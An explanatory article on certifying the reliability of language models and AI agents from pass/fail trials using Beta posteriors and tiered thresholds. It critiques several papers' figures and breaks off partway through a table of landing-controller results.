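# Bayesian certification of model reliability from pass/fail trials

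## Pass/fail trials and the Beta posterior

Bayesian certification is a method for deciding, from a record of passes and failures, whether a system is reliable enough for some purpose. An evaluator runs the system many times, marks each run pass or fail, and uses the results to calculate the probability that the system's true success rate is above a required level. If that probability is high enough, the evaluator certifies the system. Reliability engineers use this method for equipment that is too expensive to test at length. Researchers now also apply it to large language models (LLMs), because a model can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

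Bayes posed this problem in *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, published in 1763 after his death: given the number of times an event has happened and failed to happen, what is the chance that its probability lies between two given limits? Certification is the case where the lower limit is the required reliability and the upper limit is 1.

Suppose an evaluator must decide whether to certify a system that has passed 9 out of 10 trials, and the people who will rely on it require a success probability above 80%. The result is decent evidence that the system meets the requirement, but a system that falls short could also produce it without much luck. A system with a success probability of exactly 80%, which does not meet the requirement, would pass at least 9 out of 10 trials about 38% of the time, and a system at 70% would do so about 15% of the time.

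### Terms

A trial is one run of the system on one task, marked pass or fail. The success probability, θ (theta), is the unknown chance that a trial passes. The usual point estimate of θ is the observed rate, s/n, which is the number of passes divided by the number of trials. Here it is 0.9. The threshold, τ (tau), is the value that θ must exceed, here 0.80. The evaluator certifies the system only if, given the trial results, the probability that θ exceeds τ is at least the required probability, δ (delta).

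θ means nothing until someone states which trials it covers. A coding agent might succeed on 95% of small bug fixes and 40% of large migrations, and both figures might change with a different time limit or set of tools. So θ always belongs to a stated distribution of tasks and conditions: pick a task at random from that distribution, run the system under those conditions, and θ is the chance of a pass. Bayes worked under the same restriction. By the account of Richard Price, who sent the essay to the Royal Society, he was asking about an event "in given circumstances".

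The choice of distribution can greatly change the answer. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave each prompt in a benchmark its own success probability, meaning the chance of a pass when the system is given that prompt repeatedly. They tested an agent built on OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano on 27 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps of web search. The agent got 17 right in a single run. After repeated runs, the most probable number of questions with a success probability above 0.9 was only 6, and the average success probability across all 27 was around 54%.

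The last two figures don't conflict, because they describe different things. Somebody who wants to know how often the agent gets a randomly chosen question from the set right needs the average. Somebody who plans to ask it the same question every morning needs the success probability for that question. (Kher and colleagues add that if the judge who marks the answers is itself erratic, θ describes the system and the judge together.)

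### The binomial model

Suppose for a moment that someone knew θ. The chance of one particular sequence of results, say nine passes and then a failure, would be θ multiplied by itself nine times and then by 1 − θ. The failure could come in any of ten places, each with the same chance, so the chance of 9 passes in 10 trials in any order is 10θ⁹(1 − θ). For s passes in n trials the general formula is

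P(s | θ) = C(n, s) θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ

where C(n, s) is the number of orders in which s passes and n − s failures can occur. This is the binomial distribution, and Bayes derived it in the same way on the road to his main result.

The formula assumes that trials are independent, meaning the result of one does not change the chances in any other, and that every trial has the same chance θ of passing. Independence lets us multiply the probabilities of the individual results. Tasks can differ in difficulty without violating the second assumption, as long as the evaluator picks each task afresh from the stated distribution, because every trial's chance of passing before the pick is then the average over tasks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes both assumptions as common practice in LLM evaluation, though trials can be dependent, for instance when several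 questions concern one passage of text.

After the trials, the evaluator knows s and wants to estimate θ. The same formula, treated as a function of θ with s held fixed, is called the likelihood. For 9 passes in 10 trials, it is 0.39 at θ = 0.9, 0.27 at θ = 0.8, 0.12 at θ = 0.7 and 0.01 at θ = 0.5. A higher likelihood means that the observed result is more probable under that value of θ. The likelihood is not a probability distribution over θ, since the area under its curve is 1/11 rather than 1. To obtain such a distribution, the evaluator also needs a prior distribution for θ.

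### From prior to posterior

The prior is a probability distribution over θ that describes the evaluator's uncertainty before counting the trials. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood at every value of θ, then rescales the product so that the area under it is 1. The result is the posterior, the distribution over θ after counting the trials.

Any prior will do in principle. For pass/fail data, evaluators often pick one from the Beta family, whose density for θ between 0 and 1 is

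p(θ) = [Γ(a + b) / (Γ(a)Γ(b))] θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹

The two positive numbers a and b set the shape. Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial, and the fraction in square brackets only scales the curve so that the area under it is 1. Raising a moves the weight towards θ = 1, and raising b moves it towards θ = 0. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution, in which every value of θ is equally probable. The worked figures below use this prior, which is one choice among several.

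With a Beta prior the updating takes two lines of algebra. Botts (2024), in *Bayesian Statistics*, a review for reliability engineers, goes through it as follows. Start with likelihood times prior:

p(θ | s) ∝ C(n, s) θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ × [Γ(a + b) / (Γ(a)Γ(b))] θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Neither C(n, s) nor the gamma fraction depends on θ, so both can go, since the rescaling will make up for them. That leaves powers of θ and powers of 1 − θ, whose exponents add:

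p(θ | s) ∝ θᵃ⁺ˢ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹

The product of the prior and the likelihood has the shape of a Beta density with parameters a + s and b + n − s. The density must integrate to 1, so its normalizing constant is Γ(a + b + n) / (Γ(a + s)Γ(b + n − s)), and the posterior is exactly Beta(a + s, b + n − s). The evaluator can therefore find the posterior without computing an integral, by adding the number of passes, s, to a and the number of failures, n − s, to b.

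A prior is conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family. From a uniform prior, 9 passes in 10 trials give Beta(1 + 9, 1 + 1), or Beta(10, 2). If the evaluator then runs 20 more trials, Beta(10, 2) becomes the new prior, and the final posterior is the same as if the evaluator had analyzed all 30 results together. For results with more than two grades, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses the Dirichlet distribution, a many-category version of the Beta, and again adds the count in each grade to the matching parameter.

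The posterior has the following mean and variance:

mean = (a + s) / (a + b + n)

variance = (a + s)(b + n − s) / [(a + b + n)²(a + b + n + 1)]

The mean is also the probability that the next trial passes. For a uniform prior and a single failure in n trials, *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) gives this probability as n/(n + 2), which is 10/12, or 0.83, for the system in the example. This is lower than the observed pass rate of 0.90 because of the prior. Its parameters a and b can be read as pseudo-counts, as if the evaluator had seen a passes and b failures before the real trials began. The uniform prior adds one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure, so 9 out of 10 becomes 10 out of 12. These two imaginary trials matter less as the number of real trials grows.

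Pseudo-counts also show how much data it takes to shift a prior. Beta(2, 3) and Beta(20, 30) both have a mean of 0.4, but the first carries the weight of 5 trials and the second the weight of 50. Ten straight passes would move the first mean to 0.80 and the second only to 0.50. Botts describes a different convention, in which analysts set a and b to 1 plus the imaginary passes and failures, so the uniform prior has an effective sample size of zero. Both conventions are legitimate, because the uniform prior pulls the posterior mean towards one half, as two extra trials would, but leaves the peak of the posterior at s/n.

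### The clearance probability

The requirement was that θ exceed 0.80, and a posterior mean of 0.83 doesn't settle how probable that is. For that the evaluator needs the area under the posterior density to the right of τ. This area is the clearance probability:

P(θ > τ | s, n) = 1 − F(τ; a + s, b + n − s)

The clearance probability is 1 − F(τ), where F is the cumulative distribution function of the Beta posterior and F(τ) is the area under the posterior density to the left of τ. The evaluator certifies the model if this probability is at least δ. In SciPy, a Python library, `beta(10, 2).sf(0.8)` computes the probability for 9 passes in 10 trials and a threshold of 0.80. Kher and colleagues apply the same expression to each prompt in a benchmark.

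With a uniform prior there is also a way to get the number on a pocket calculator. The probability that θ exceeds τ, after s passes in n trials, equals the probability that a binomial count with n + 1 draws at rate τ comes to at most s:

P(θ > τ | s, n) = P(X ≤ s), where X ~ Binomial(n + 1, τ)

A thought experiment from Bayes' essay makes it fairly natural that a statement about the unknown θ reduces to one about a binomial with the known rate τ, and that this binomial has one more draw than there were trials. Bayes imagined a level table on which a ball is equally likely to come to rest anywhere. Someone throws a ball and draws a line through the place where it stops, then throws another ball n times. Each of these later throws counts as a pass if the ball stops to the left of the line. If positions are measured from the left edge as fractions of the table's width, the line's position is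 θ, its prior is uniform, and each later throw passes with probability θ, exactly as in the pass/fail model.

Bayes himself went on to compute areas under a curve, but the table also gives a shorter argument:

1. There are n + 1 resting places in all, one for the first ball and n for the later throws. Each is an independent, uniformly random position between 0 and 1.
2. If there were s passes, exactly s later throws stopped to the left of the first ball. So the first ball, whose position is θ, is number s + 1 counting from the left.
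3. Position number s + 1 lies to the right of τ exactly when at most s of the n + 1 positions lie to the left of τ.
4. Each position lies to the left of τ with probability τ, independently of the others, so the number that do is a binomial count with n + 1 draws at rate τ.

The evaluator has learned that the first ball is number s + 1. This doesn't change the odds of where number s + 1 lies, because all n + 1 positions arise in the same way and each was equally likely to take that rank. The extra draw is therefore θ itself.

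The identity is a standard fact about Beta integrals. NIST's *Incomplete Beta Functions* lists it in the complementary form, where the area to the left of τ equals the chance of s + 1 or more successes. For any Beta prior with whole-number a and b, the area to the right of τ equals the chance of at most a + s − 1 successes in a + b + n − 1 draws.

For 9 passes in 10 against 0.80, the calculation needs 11 draws at rate 0.8 and the chance of at most 9 successes. It is quicker to subtract the chances of 10 and 11:

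1 − 11 × 0.8¹⁰ × 0.2 − 0.8¹¹ = 1 − 0.236 − 0.086 = 0.678

So the system has about a 68% probability of meeting the requirement and about a 32% probability of not meeting it. (The 38% in the opening example was instead the chance of seeing 9 or more passes from a system known to have 80% reliability, and it involves no prior.) An evaluator who wants to be 90% or 95% sure should not certify on this record. A perfect 10 out of 10 would raise the probability of meeting the requirement to 1 − 0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.914, which is enough for a 0.90 threshold but not for 0.95.

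A more familiar way to treat ten trials is to put an error bar on the observed rate. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many observations follow a bell curve. For 9 out of 10 it gives a 95% interval of 0.90 ± 0.19, whose upper end of 1.09 is impossible for a probability. For 10 out of 10 it gives 1.00 ± 0, which implies complete certainty after ten trials. Bowyer and colleagues warn against using the formula for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. They simulated evaluations with values of θ picked uniformly between 0 and 1, and even at n = 100 the formula's nominal 95% intervals contained the true θ only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the Beta posterior stayed close to their stated level even at small n. The simulation favours the posterior, since θ was drawn from the same uniform distribution used as the prior. But the bell-curve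 formula itself is at fault, because the Wilson score interval, a frequentist method with no prior, also performed well.

The observed rate alone also hides how much testing lies behind it. Here is the original case beside a perfect record and a longer run at the same observed rate, all with a uniform prior and a threshold of 0.80:

| Passes | Posterior | Posterior mean | Standard deviation | Clearance probability |
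|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | Beta(10, 2) | 0.833 | 0.103 | 0.678 |
| 10 of 10 | Beta(11, 1) | 0.917 | 0.077 | 0.914 |
| 90 of 100 | Beta(91, 11) | 0.892 | 0.031 | 0.995 |

A system that passes 90 of 100 trials almost certainly exceeds the threshold, while one that passes 9 of 10 has about a one in three chance of falling short. The posterior mean is higher with 100 trials, 0.892 rather than 0.833, because the pseudo-counts matter less, but most of the difference comes from the narrower posterior. The threshold is only a third of a standard deviation below the posterior mean with 10 trials, and three standard deviations below it with 100.

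Price made a similar comparison in the appendix he added to Bayes' essay. He imagined a person who knows nothing about a lottery, listens to the draws, and asks whether blanks make up less than nine tenths of the tickets. Price put the probability of that at 0.6589 after 10 blanks in 11 draws, 0.527 after 40 in 44, and 0.44109 after 100 in 110. If a blank counts as a pass and the threshold is 0.9, the clearance probability rises from 0.34 to 0.47 to 0.56, although the observed pass rate is 10/11 each time. The binomial identity gives the first value: 1 − 12 × 0.9¹¹ × 0.1 − 0.9¹² = 0.341.

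## Tiers defined by a threshold and a required probability

A record of 9 passes in 10 trials gives a clearance probability of 0.678 at a threshold of 0.80. At a threshold of 0.60, the binomial identity gives 1 − 11 × 0.6¹⁰ × 0.4 − 0.6¹¹ = 0.970. An evaluator who wants to be 95% sure can therefore certify that the system succeeds more than 60% of the time. For a graded certificate, the evaluator fixes several thresholds in rising order, τ₁ < τ₂ < τ₃ and so on, and reports the highest one that the record supports.

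Each threshold defines a tier, and each tier k has its own required probability δₖ. The evaluator grants tier k if

P(θ > τₖ | s, n) > δₖ

and the system receives the highest tier for which this holds, or no tier if it holds for none. Adam (2026), in *HB-Eval*, states the rule in this form for AI agents, using the Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s) posterior that follows from a uniform prior. Adam, an independent researcher in Khartoum, posted the preprint in June 2026 without peer review. It has three tiers:

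| Tier | Intended use | Threshold τ | Required probability δ | Pass mark in 1,000 trials | Clearance probability for 9 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervised | 0.60 | 0.95 | 626 | 0.970 |
| 2 | Production with oversight | 0.80 | 0.95 | 821 | 0.678 |
| 3 | Autonomous | 0.95 | 0.99 | 966 | 0.102 |

The pass mark is the smallest number of passes that earns the tier. The last two columns are not Adam's figures; they follow from the binomial identity. On this rule alone, 9 passes in 10 trials earn Tier 1. (Adam asks for a clearance probability above δ, where the usual wording is "at least δ". With these thresholds no record can land exactly on 0.95 or 0.99, so the two versions always agree.)

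### Why each tier needs two numbers

The threshold is the reliability that the certificate claims the system exceeds, and the required probability is how sure the evaluator must be of that claim. A tier needs both. Without a required probability, the evaluator could not distinguish 9 passes in 10 trials from 90 in 100, and the probability must refer to a specific threshold to have any meaning. For example, after 820 passes in 1,000 trials, an evaluator can be 95% sure that θ exceeds 0.799 and 99% sure that it exceeds 0.790. Both statements are correct, but the evaluator can't decide whether to certify the system until someone has specified the threshold and the required probability.

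The two numbers also affect the pass mark differently. For Tier 2 with 1,000 trials, the pass mark is 821. Raising δ from 0.95 to 0.99 moves it to 830, while raising τ from 0.80 to 0.85 moves it to 869. The required probability only determines how far the observed rate must exceed the threshold, and that margin shrinks as the evaluator runs more trials. With unlimited testing, the margin would vanish, and any system with θ above τ would meet any δ below 1. With only ten trials, a perfect record earns Tier 2 if δ is 0.90 but not if it is 0.95.

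Safety engineers have long stated reliability claims as a pair like this. The protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has to shut down the reactor when something goes wrong. As Bishop and Povyakalo (2020), in *A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand*, describe, testers put its final version through 5,000 simulated demands, to support the claim that it fails on at most 1 demand in 1,000, at 99% confidence. The calculation is short. A system that fails each demand with probability q gets through N demands without a failure with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. The testers reject every q for which that chance falls below α, here 1%, and the largest q that remains is at most

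ln(1/α) / N

For 5,000 demands this is 4.605 / 5,000, or about 0.0009, which just meets the claim. The confidence level is a frequentist quantity, so it isn't the probability that θ exceeds a threshold. But for a failure-free record, a uniform prior gives nearly the same number. The clearance probability at a threshold of 0.999 is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰¹ = 0.993.

Rearranging the formula gives the number of failure-free demands needed for any threshold and required probability. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates these numbers. Showing a failure probability below 0.1 takes about 30 demands at 95% confidence and 46 at 99%, and showing one below 0.01 takes 300 and 460. So cutting the permitted failure probability tenfold requires ten times as many demands, while going from 95% to 99% confidence requires only about 50% more.

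### Nested tiers

Suppose θ is exactly 0.80 and the evaluator runs 1,000 trials. The system qualifies only for Tier 1, because Tier 2 requires θ above 0.80. Granting it Tier 2 or Tier 3 would be a false certification, meaning a certificate for a system whose θ is at or below the tier's threshold. Since there are two ways to overclaim, one might expect their probabilities to add up, making a certificate with many tiers riskier than one with few.

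That doesn't happen, because the claims are nested. If θ is above 0.95 then it is also above 0.80 and above 0.60, so for any posterior

P(θ > 0.95) ≤ P(θ > 0.80) ≤ P(θ > 0.60)

Adam's required probabilities also never fall from one tier to the next. If a record makes the probability that θ exceeds 0.95 greater than 0.99, it also makes the probability that θ exceeds each lower threshold greater than 0.95. Any record that qualifies for Tier 3 therefore qualifies for Tier 2, and the pass marks rise with the tier. The chance of granting a tier whose threshold θ does not exceed is then the chance of reaching the pass mark for the lowest such tier. In the example, this is the chance of 821 or more passes in 1,000 when θ is 0.80, or about 5.1%. It is smaller for any θ between 0.60 and 0.80, and adding further tiers above Tier 2 would not change it.

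In general, if θ lies above τⱼ but not above τⱼ₊₁, and mⱼ₊₁ is the pass mark for tier j + 1, then

P(overclaim) = P(s ≥ mⱼ₊₁ | θ) ≤ P(s ≥ mⱼ₊₁ | θ = τⱼ₊₁)

All of this depends on the pass marks rising, and a careless choice of δ can upset that. Imagine a designer who reasons that high reliability is hard to demonstrate and so asks for less certainty at the higher tier. The lower tier has τ = 0.80 and δ = 0.95, and the higher one has τ = 0.85 and δ = 0.80. A system passes 19 of 20 trials. Its clearance probabilities are

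1 − 21 × 0.8²⁰ × 0.2 − 0.8²¹ = 0.942 at the lower threshold

1 − 21 × 0.85²⁰ × 0.15 − 0.85²¹ = 0.845 at the higher threshold

So the system receives the higher tier under the rule, although the evaluator has just found the evidence too weak for the lower one. The lower tier requires 20 passes in 20 trials, while the higher tier requires only 19. If θ is really 0.80, the chance of reaching the lower tier's mark is 0.8²⁰, or 1.2%, but the chance of overclaiming is 6.9%, because 19 passes are enough to earn the higher tier.

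With 1,000 trials, the same two tiers have pass marks of 821 and 860, which are in the right order, so a designer who looked only at large samples would miss the fault. The simplest way to prevent it is never to let δ fall as τ rises, which keeps the pass marks in order at every sample size. The alternative is to require a system to pass every lower tier as well.

### What HB-Eval measured

Adam studies how often an agent succeeds when something in its environment goes wrong. In HB-Eval, 80% of the trials include a deliberate fault: an adversarial instruction, corrupted context, a failed tool, random noise, or what Adam calls a cascade, which combines an adversarial instruction with corrupted context. The tasks cover fields such as medicine, logistics and emergency response, and each has hard constraints, such as a vehicle's maximum load. θ is therefore the agent's success rate in a stress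 test, and Adam notes that the mix of faults does not match how often they occur in any real deployment.

The preprint covers about 14,000 trials in three sets: 6,000 on six open-weight models, 4,998 on five, and 3,002 on three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pass criterion differs between sets. In the 6,000-trial set, an agent passes if it scores at least 0.70 for recovering from the fault and at least 0.50 for efficiency. In the 4,998-trial set, it passes if a weighted score reaches 0.70, with 60% of the weight on fixed rules that check the constraints and 40% on the tested model's own judgement of its answer. For the closed models, the judge is another model, Llama-4-Maverick.

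The Beta posterior is only one of the conditions for a tier. An agent must also meet all of these:

| Criterion | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure resilience (quality of recovery from faults) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Planning efficiency (fewest possible steps over steps taken, less a penalty for violations) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Intentional recovery (share of recoveries guided by a stored similar case) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
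| Traceability of reasoning, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Consistency over successive runs (provisional) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Success rate in the weakest field | 40% | 65% | 90% |
| Resistance to adversarial faults | none set | 70% | 90% |
| Constraint violations per scenario, below | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Success lost to cascade faults, in percentage points, below | 30 | 20 | 10 |

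These extra conditions stop a good average from hiding a bad field or a brittle way of recovering. But they are cutoffs on observed values and don't account for chance. In a set with 1,000 trials per model and five fields, each field gets about 200 trials, and an observed success rate of 65% on 200 trials has a standard error of more than 3 percentage points. An agent could meet or miss that condition by luck, a problem the posterior addresses only for the overall rate. Intentional recovery is also a proportion, so an evaluator could give it a Beta posterior too.

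Adam's main finding is that no model reached Tier 2 or Tier 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came closest, with an observed rate of 79.5%. If the reported rates are right, this finding follows without further calculation. When a system passes more than half its trials but its observed rate is below the threshold, a uniform prior gives a clearance probability below one half, so no model under 80% could have earned Tier 2. The result describes an older generation of models, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all three closed models.

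Several of the clearance probabilities that Adam prints beside the verdicts do not match the observed pass rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a printed value of 0.91 at a threshold of 0.80, but 795 passes in 1,000 trials would give about one in three. Llama-4-Maverick, with an observed rate of 73.0%, has a printed value of 0.89. On roughly 1,000 trials, its clearance probability is almost 1 at a threshold of 0.60 and almost 0 at 0.80, so 0.89 fits neither tier. Adam lists GPT-4o at 45.9% and Llama-3.3-70B at 42.2% as Tier 1, although that tier is for systems above 60%. Llama-3.3-70B also has the highest printed probability, 0.99.

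Under this rule, the observed rates of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-4-Maverick and GPT-OSS-120B (70.9%) clear the Tier 1 threshold easily, while GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B have no chance of clearing it. Llama-4-Scout's observed rate of 61.4% is above 60%, but the model misses the tier because its probability of clearing the threshold is only about 0.8. The other criteria are even harder to meet. Intentional recovery is about 0.2 for the six models with published values, and Tier 1 requires 0.60.

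There are other reasons to be cautious about the preprint's numbers. Adam reports that the two open-weight sets agree on an overall reliability near 36%, and takes this as a sign that the method didn't produce the result. But the five rates in the 4,998-trial set average about 56%. Adam also writes that the two sets share no models, but Llama-3.3-70B is in both. The HB-Eval package page for the project's software kit offers a "tier certification" for any agent trajectory, which is the log of a single run. One passed trial gives a clearance probability of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 at the lowest threshold, far below the required 0.95, so the Beta rule cannot justify a certificate from one run.

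HB-Eval is therefore better used as a statement of the method than as evidence about particular models. This doesn't affect the rule itself, which any reader can recompute.

### Borrowed safety levels

Adam labels the tiers with safety integrity levels, or SILs, and with ASILs, their automotive counterparts. SILs come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that carry out safety functions, such as opening a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats. For functions called on only occasionally, the standard defines each level by a band of probabilities of failure per demand. The last two columns below give the numbers of failure-free demands that Ladkin and Littlewood calculate for the upper limit of each band.

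| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Success probability | Demands at 95% confidence | Demands at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.90 to 0.99 | 30 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.99 to 0.999 | 300 | 460 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.999 to 0.9999 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.9999 to 0.99999 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

Adam matches Tier 2 to SIL 1–2, but a success probability of 80% means one failure in every five demands, which is twice the limit for the lowest level. *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, uses the term "sub-SIL" for functions that reduce risk by a factor of ten or less. A function that works 80% of the time reduces risk by a factor of five. Adam matches Tier 3 to SIL 2–3, but the tier's 95% threshold only reaches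 SIL 1. A system just above that threshold would fail about fifty times as often as SIL 3 allows.

The thresholds are minimums, but that doesn't justify Adam's labels, because a certificate supports only the threshold it states, however good the system may turn out to be. The fact that SILs count only dangerous failures doesn't justify the labels either. An agent that leaves out a required output field fails the trial, but this may not hurt anyone. If many failed trials are harmless, the observed rate estimates something other than what a SIL limits, and the evaluator would have to sort the failures by danger before making any comparison.

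The standard's approach to testing is also much stricter than that of Tier 2, which permits 179 failures in 1,000 trials. Bishop and Povyakalo list the standard's assumptions for statistical tests of protection systems, one of which is that no failure occurs in the whole series. If one does, engineers correct the software and restart the tests from the beginning.

Adam describes the mapping as "evidence guidance, not normative certification", and acknowledges that achieving a SIL also requires assurance of the development process. That is the right reading, although the preprint's subtitle includes "SIL/ASIL Certification". A SIL belongs to a particular safety function, and software takes the SIL of the function it helps carry out. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who want to "put in the numbers" from past operation and conclude that their software is good for SIL 2 or SIL 3, and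 warn that this generally won't work.

A certificate can avoid the problem by keeping its labels separate. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), uses tiers to record how much an agent does without human approval. A separate three-level scale records the source of the evidence: the institution's own assertion, tests in its own environment, or tests by an independent assessor. The autonomy tier is part of the claim under test, along with the permitted actions and the controls around the agent. In HB-Eval, an agent qualifies for autonomous use by having a higher success probability, although how reliable it needs to be depends a good deal on what it is allowed to do.

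### The example of 820 passes in 1,000

Adam uses a model with 82% observed reliability on 1,000 trials to show why an observed rate above the threshold isn't enough. By Adam's figures, the probability that θ exceeds 0.80 is 0.89, so the model misses Tier 2, which requires a probability of 0.95.

The verdict is correct, but the clearance probability is about 0.94, not the roughly 0.89 that Adam's figure implies. By the binomial identity, this probability equals the chance of at most 820 successes in 1,001 draws at rate 0.8. The expected number of successes is 800.8 with a standard deviation of 12.66, so 820 is just over 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance is about 0.94. In SciPy, `beta(821, 181).sf(0.8)` gives the same value. This calculation uses the uniform prior that Adam states, so the prior doesn't explain the difference.

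An observed rate of 82% gives a clearance probability of 0.89 when the number of trials is somewhere between 600 and 650. With 1,000 trials, 0.89 corresponds to 816 passes, so a reader who trusts the printed figure would think the model was five passes short of Tier 2. In fact, 821 passes give a clearance probability of 0.9504, which earns the tier, so the model was one pass short.

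## Why an observed rate near the threshold misleads

An observed rate of 82% did not earn a tier with a threshold of 80%. A simpler rule would certify any system whose observed rate reaches the threshold, without needing a prior or a required probability. However, that rule is wrong most often for systems whose true rate is close to the threshold.

The observed pass rate varies from one series of trials to the next, even when the system stays the same. Its standard deviation is √(θ(1 − θ)/n), where θ is the system's true pass rate and n is the number of trials. For θ = 0.80 and n = 100, this is 4 percentage points, so observed rates of 76% and 84% are both ordinary.

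These deviations go in both directions. If a system's θ is exactly at the threshold, its observed rate will therefore be at or above the threshold in about half of all test series and below it in the rest. More trials bring the observed rate closer to θ, but θ equals the threshold, so the results stay split around it however long testing continues.

A certificate claims that θ is above the threshold, and for this system the claim is false. So a rule that compares the observed rate with the threshold will falsely certify it about half the time, and no amount of testing will make that error rare. The binomial distribution gives the exact chances for a threshold of 0.80:

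| Trials | Passes needed for 80% | Chance of reaching it if θ = 0.80 | Chance of reaching it if θ = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 68% | 62% |
| 100 | 80 | 56% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 52% | 6.7% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 51% | under 0.0001% |

(The chances at θ = 0.80 are a little over half because a result of exactly 80% counts as reaching the threshold. If the rule required more than 80%, they would be 38%, 46% and so on, approaching one half from below.)

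More trials make the rule more reliable for a system at 0.78. The range of θ in which the rule is unreliable narrows roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but it never disappears. With 1,000 trials, the Tier 2 rule requires 821 passes rather than 800, which limits the chance of error for a system exactly at the threshold to about 5%.

### A trust ladder for deployment agents

Software teams commonly use an automated pipeline to build code, test it and release it to users. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes letting AI agents take over decisions in that pipeline, such as whether to roll back a faulty release. The agents gain authority in four steps. At T0 an agent only makes recommendations, and at T1 it may act if a human approves each action. At T2 it acts alone within narrow limits, for example by rolling back a release that has reached at most 20% of traffic.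 At T3 it can act fully on its own, under continuous audit and with a kill switch.

Promotion depends on an observed rate over a fixed number of cases. The requirements in the table come from Baqar and colleagues. The other figures follow from the binomial distribution, with a uniform prior for the clearance probabilities and the pass marks.

| Promotion | Requirement | Smallest record that meets it | Chance of promotion for an agent exactly at the threshold | Clearance probability of that record | Pass mark if δ = 0.95 |
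|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 to T1 | 85% accuracy over 30 decisions | 26 of 30 | 52% | 0.51 | 29 of 30 |
| T1 to T2 | 90% agreement with human approvers over 50 actions | 45 of 50 | 62% | 0.40 | 49 of 50 |
| T2 to T3 | 95% success over 100 deployments | 95 of 100 | 62% | 0.39 | 99 of 100 |

An agent that just qualifies for full autonomy is more likely than not to fall short of the 95% that the ladder requires. The top rung is in effect a Beta rule with a required probability of 0.39, which hardly anyone would choose explicitly. With δ = 0.95, each rung would allow one failure instead of four or five.

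Agents below the threshold can also pass by chance. An agent with a true success probability of 93% would have at least 95 successes in 100 deployments about 29% of the time. An agent at 90%, which fails twice as often as the ladder allows, would still pass about 6% of the time.

Besides the percentages, Baqar and colleagues call for expert review and automated testing before each promotion, and the highest level allows no policy violations in the 100 deployments. An expert who reads the logs of the five failed deployments may find a shared cause that the count alone doesn't show, but only confirming that the agent succeeded 95 times adds nothing, because the sampling error remains.

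The condition on violations also uses a pass/fail record, so a Beta posterior applies in the same way. With a uniform prior, 100 deployments without a violation make it 95% probable that more than 97.1% of deployments would be free of violations. The record is therefore quite compatible with a violation rate of 2 in 100. The rollout in the paper's case study, an eight-week trial on one web service, went no higher than T2, so it provides no evidence about agents promoted by the top rung.

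Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, likewise argues that an agent shouldn't gain authority just because a small-sample percentage has crossed a displayed threshold. Jarmak notes that a practitioner article proposes promoting agents at roughly 95% unmodified approvals but reports no measurement to support that cutoff. The monograph recommends first deciding what difference in performance would change the decision, then collecting enough observations to detect it.

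### Twelve landing controllers

The ladder shows what the observed-rate rule would do in theory. In *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, Jiang and Yang (2026) applied that rule and a Beta rule to the same controllers, which were trained to land a simulated craft in two dimensions. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a reward. Jiang and Yang froze 12 versions, or checkpoints, and tested each in fresh simulations. Ten came from the PPO algorithm, one for each million steps of training up to 10 million, and two came from the SAC algorithm, after 1 million and 2 million steps.

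Each trial, or rollout, was one landing attempt with randomly varied starting altitude, speed and pitch, along with sensor noise and other disturbances. The controller passed only if it landed close enough to the target, with both legs touching the ground and its vertical speed, horizontal speed and pitch within bounds.

The threshold was 0.95 and the prior was uniform. After every rollout, the rule recalculated the clearance probability and gave one of three results:

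- approve, if the clearance probability was at least 0.95
- reject, if it was 0.05 or less
- continue testing, if it was anywhere in between

No decision could come before rollout 30, and testing ended at rollout 100. A minimum is essential because a uniform prior gives a probability of exactly 0.05 that θ exceeds 0.95, so without one the rule would reject every controller before its first rollout.

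For comparison, Jiang and Yang also applied the simple rule, which approves any controller with a success rate above 95%.

| Controller | Success rate | Verdict from success rate | Clearance probability | Rollouts used | Verdict from Beta rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-1M | 41.3% | Reject | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-2M | 89.8% | Reject | 0.0123 | 32 | Reject |
| PPO-3M | 82.1% | Reject | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
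| PPO-4M | 78.9% | Reject | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
| PPO-5M | 79.4% | Reject | 0.0000 | 30 | Reject |
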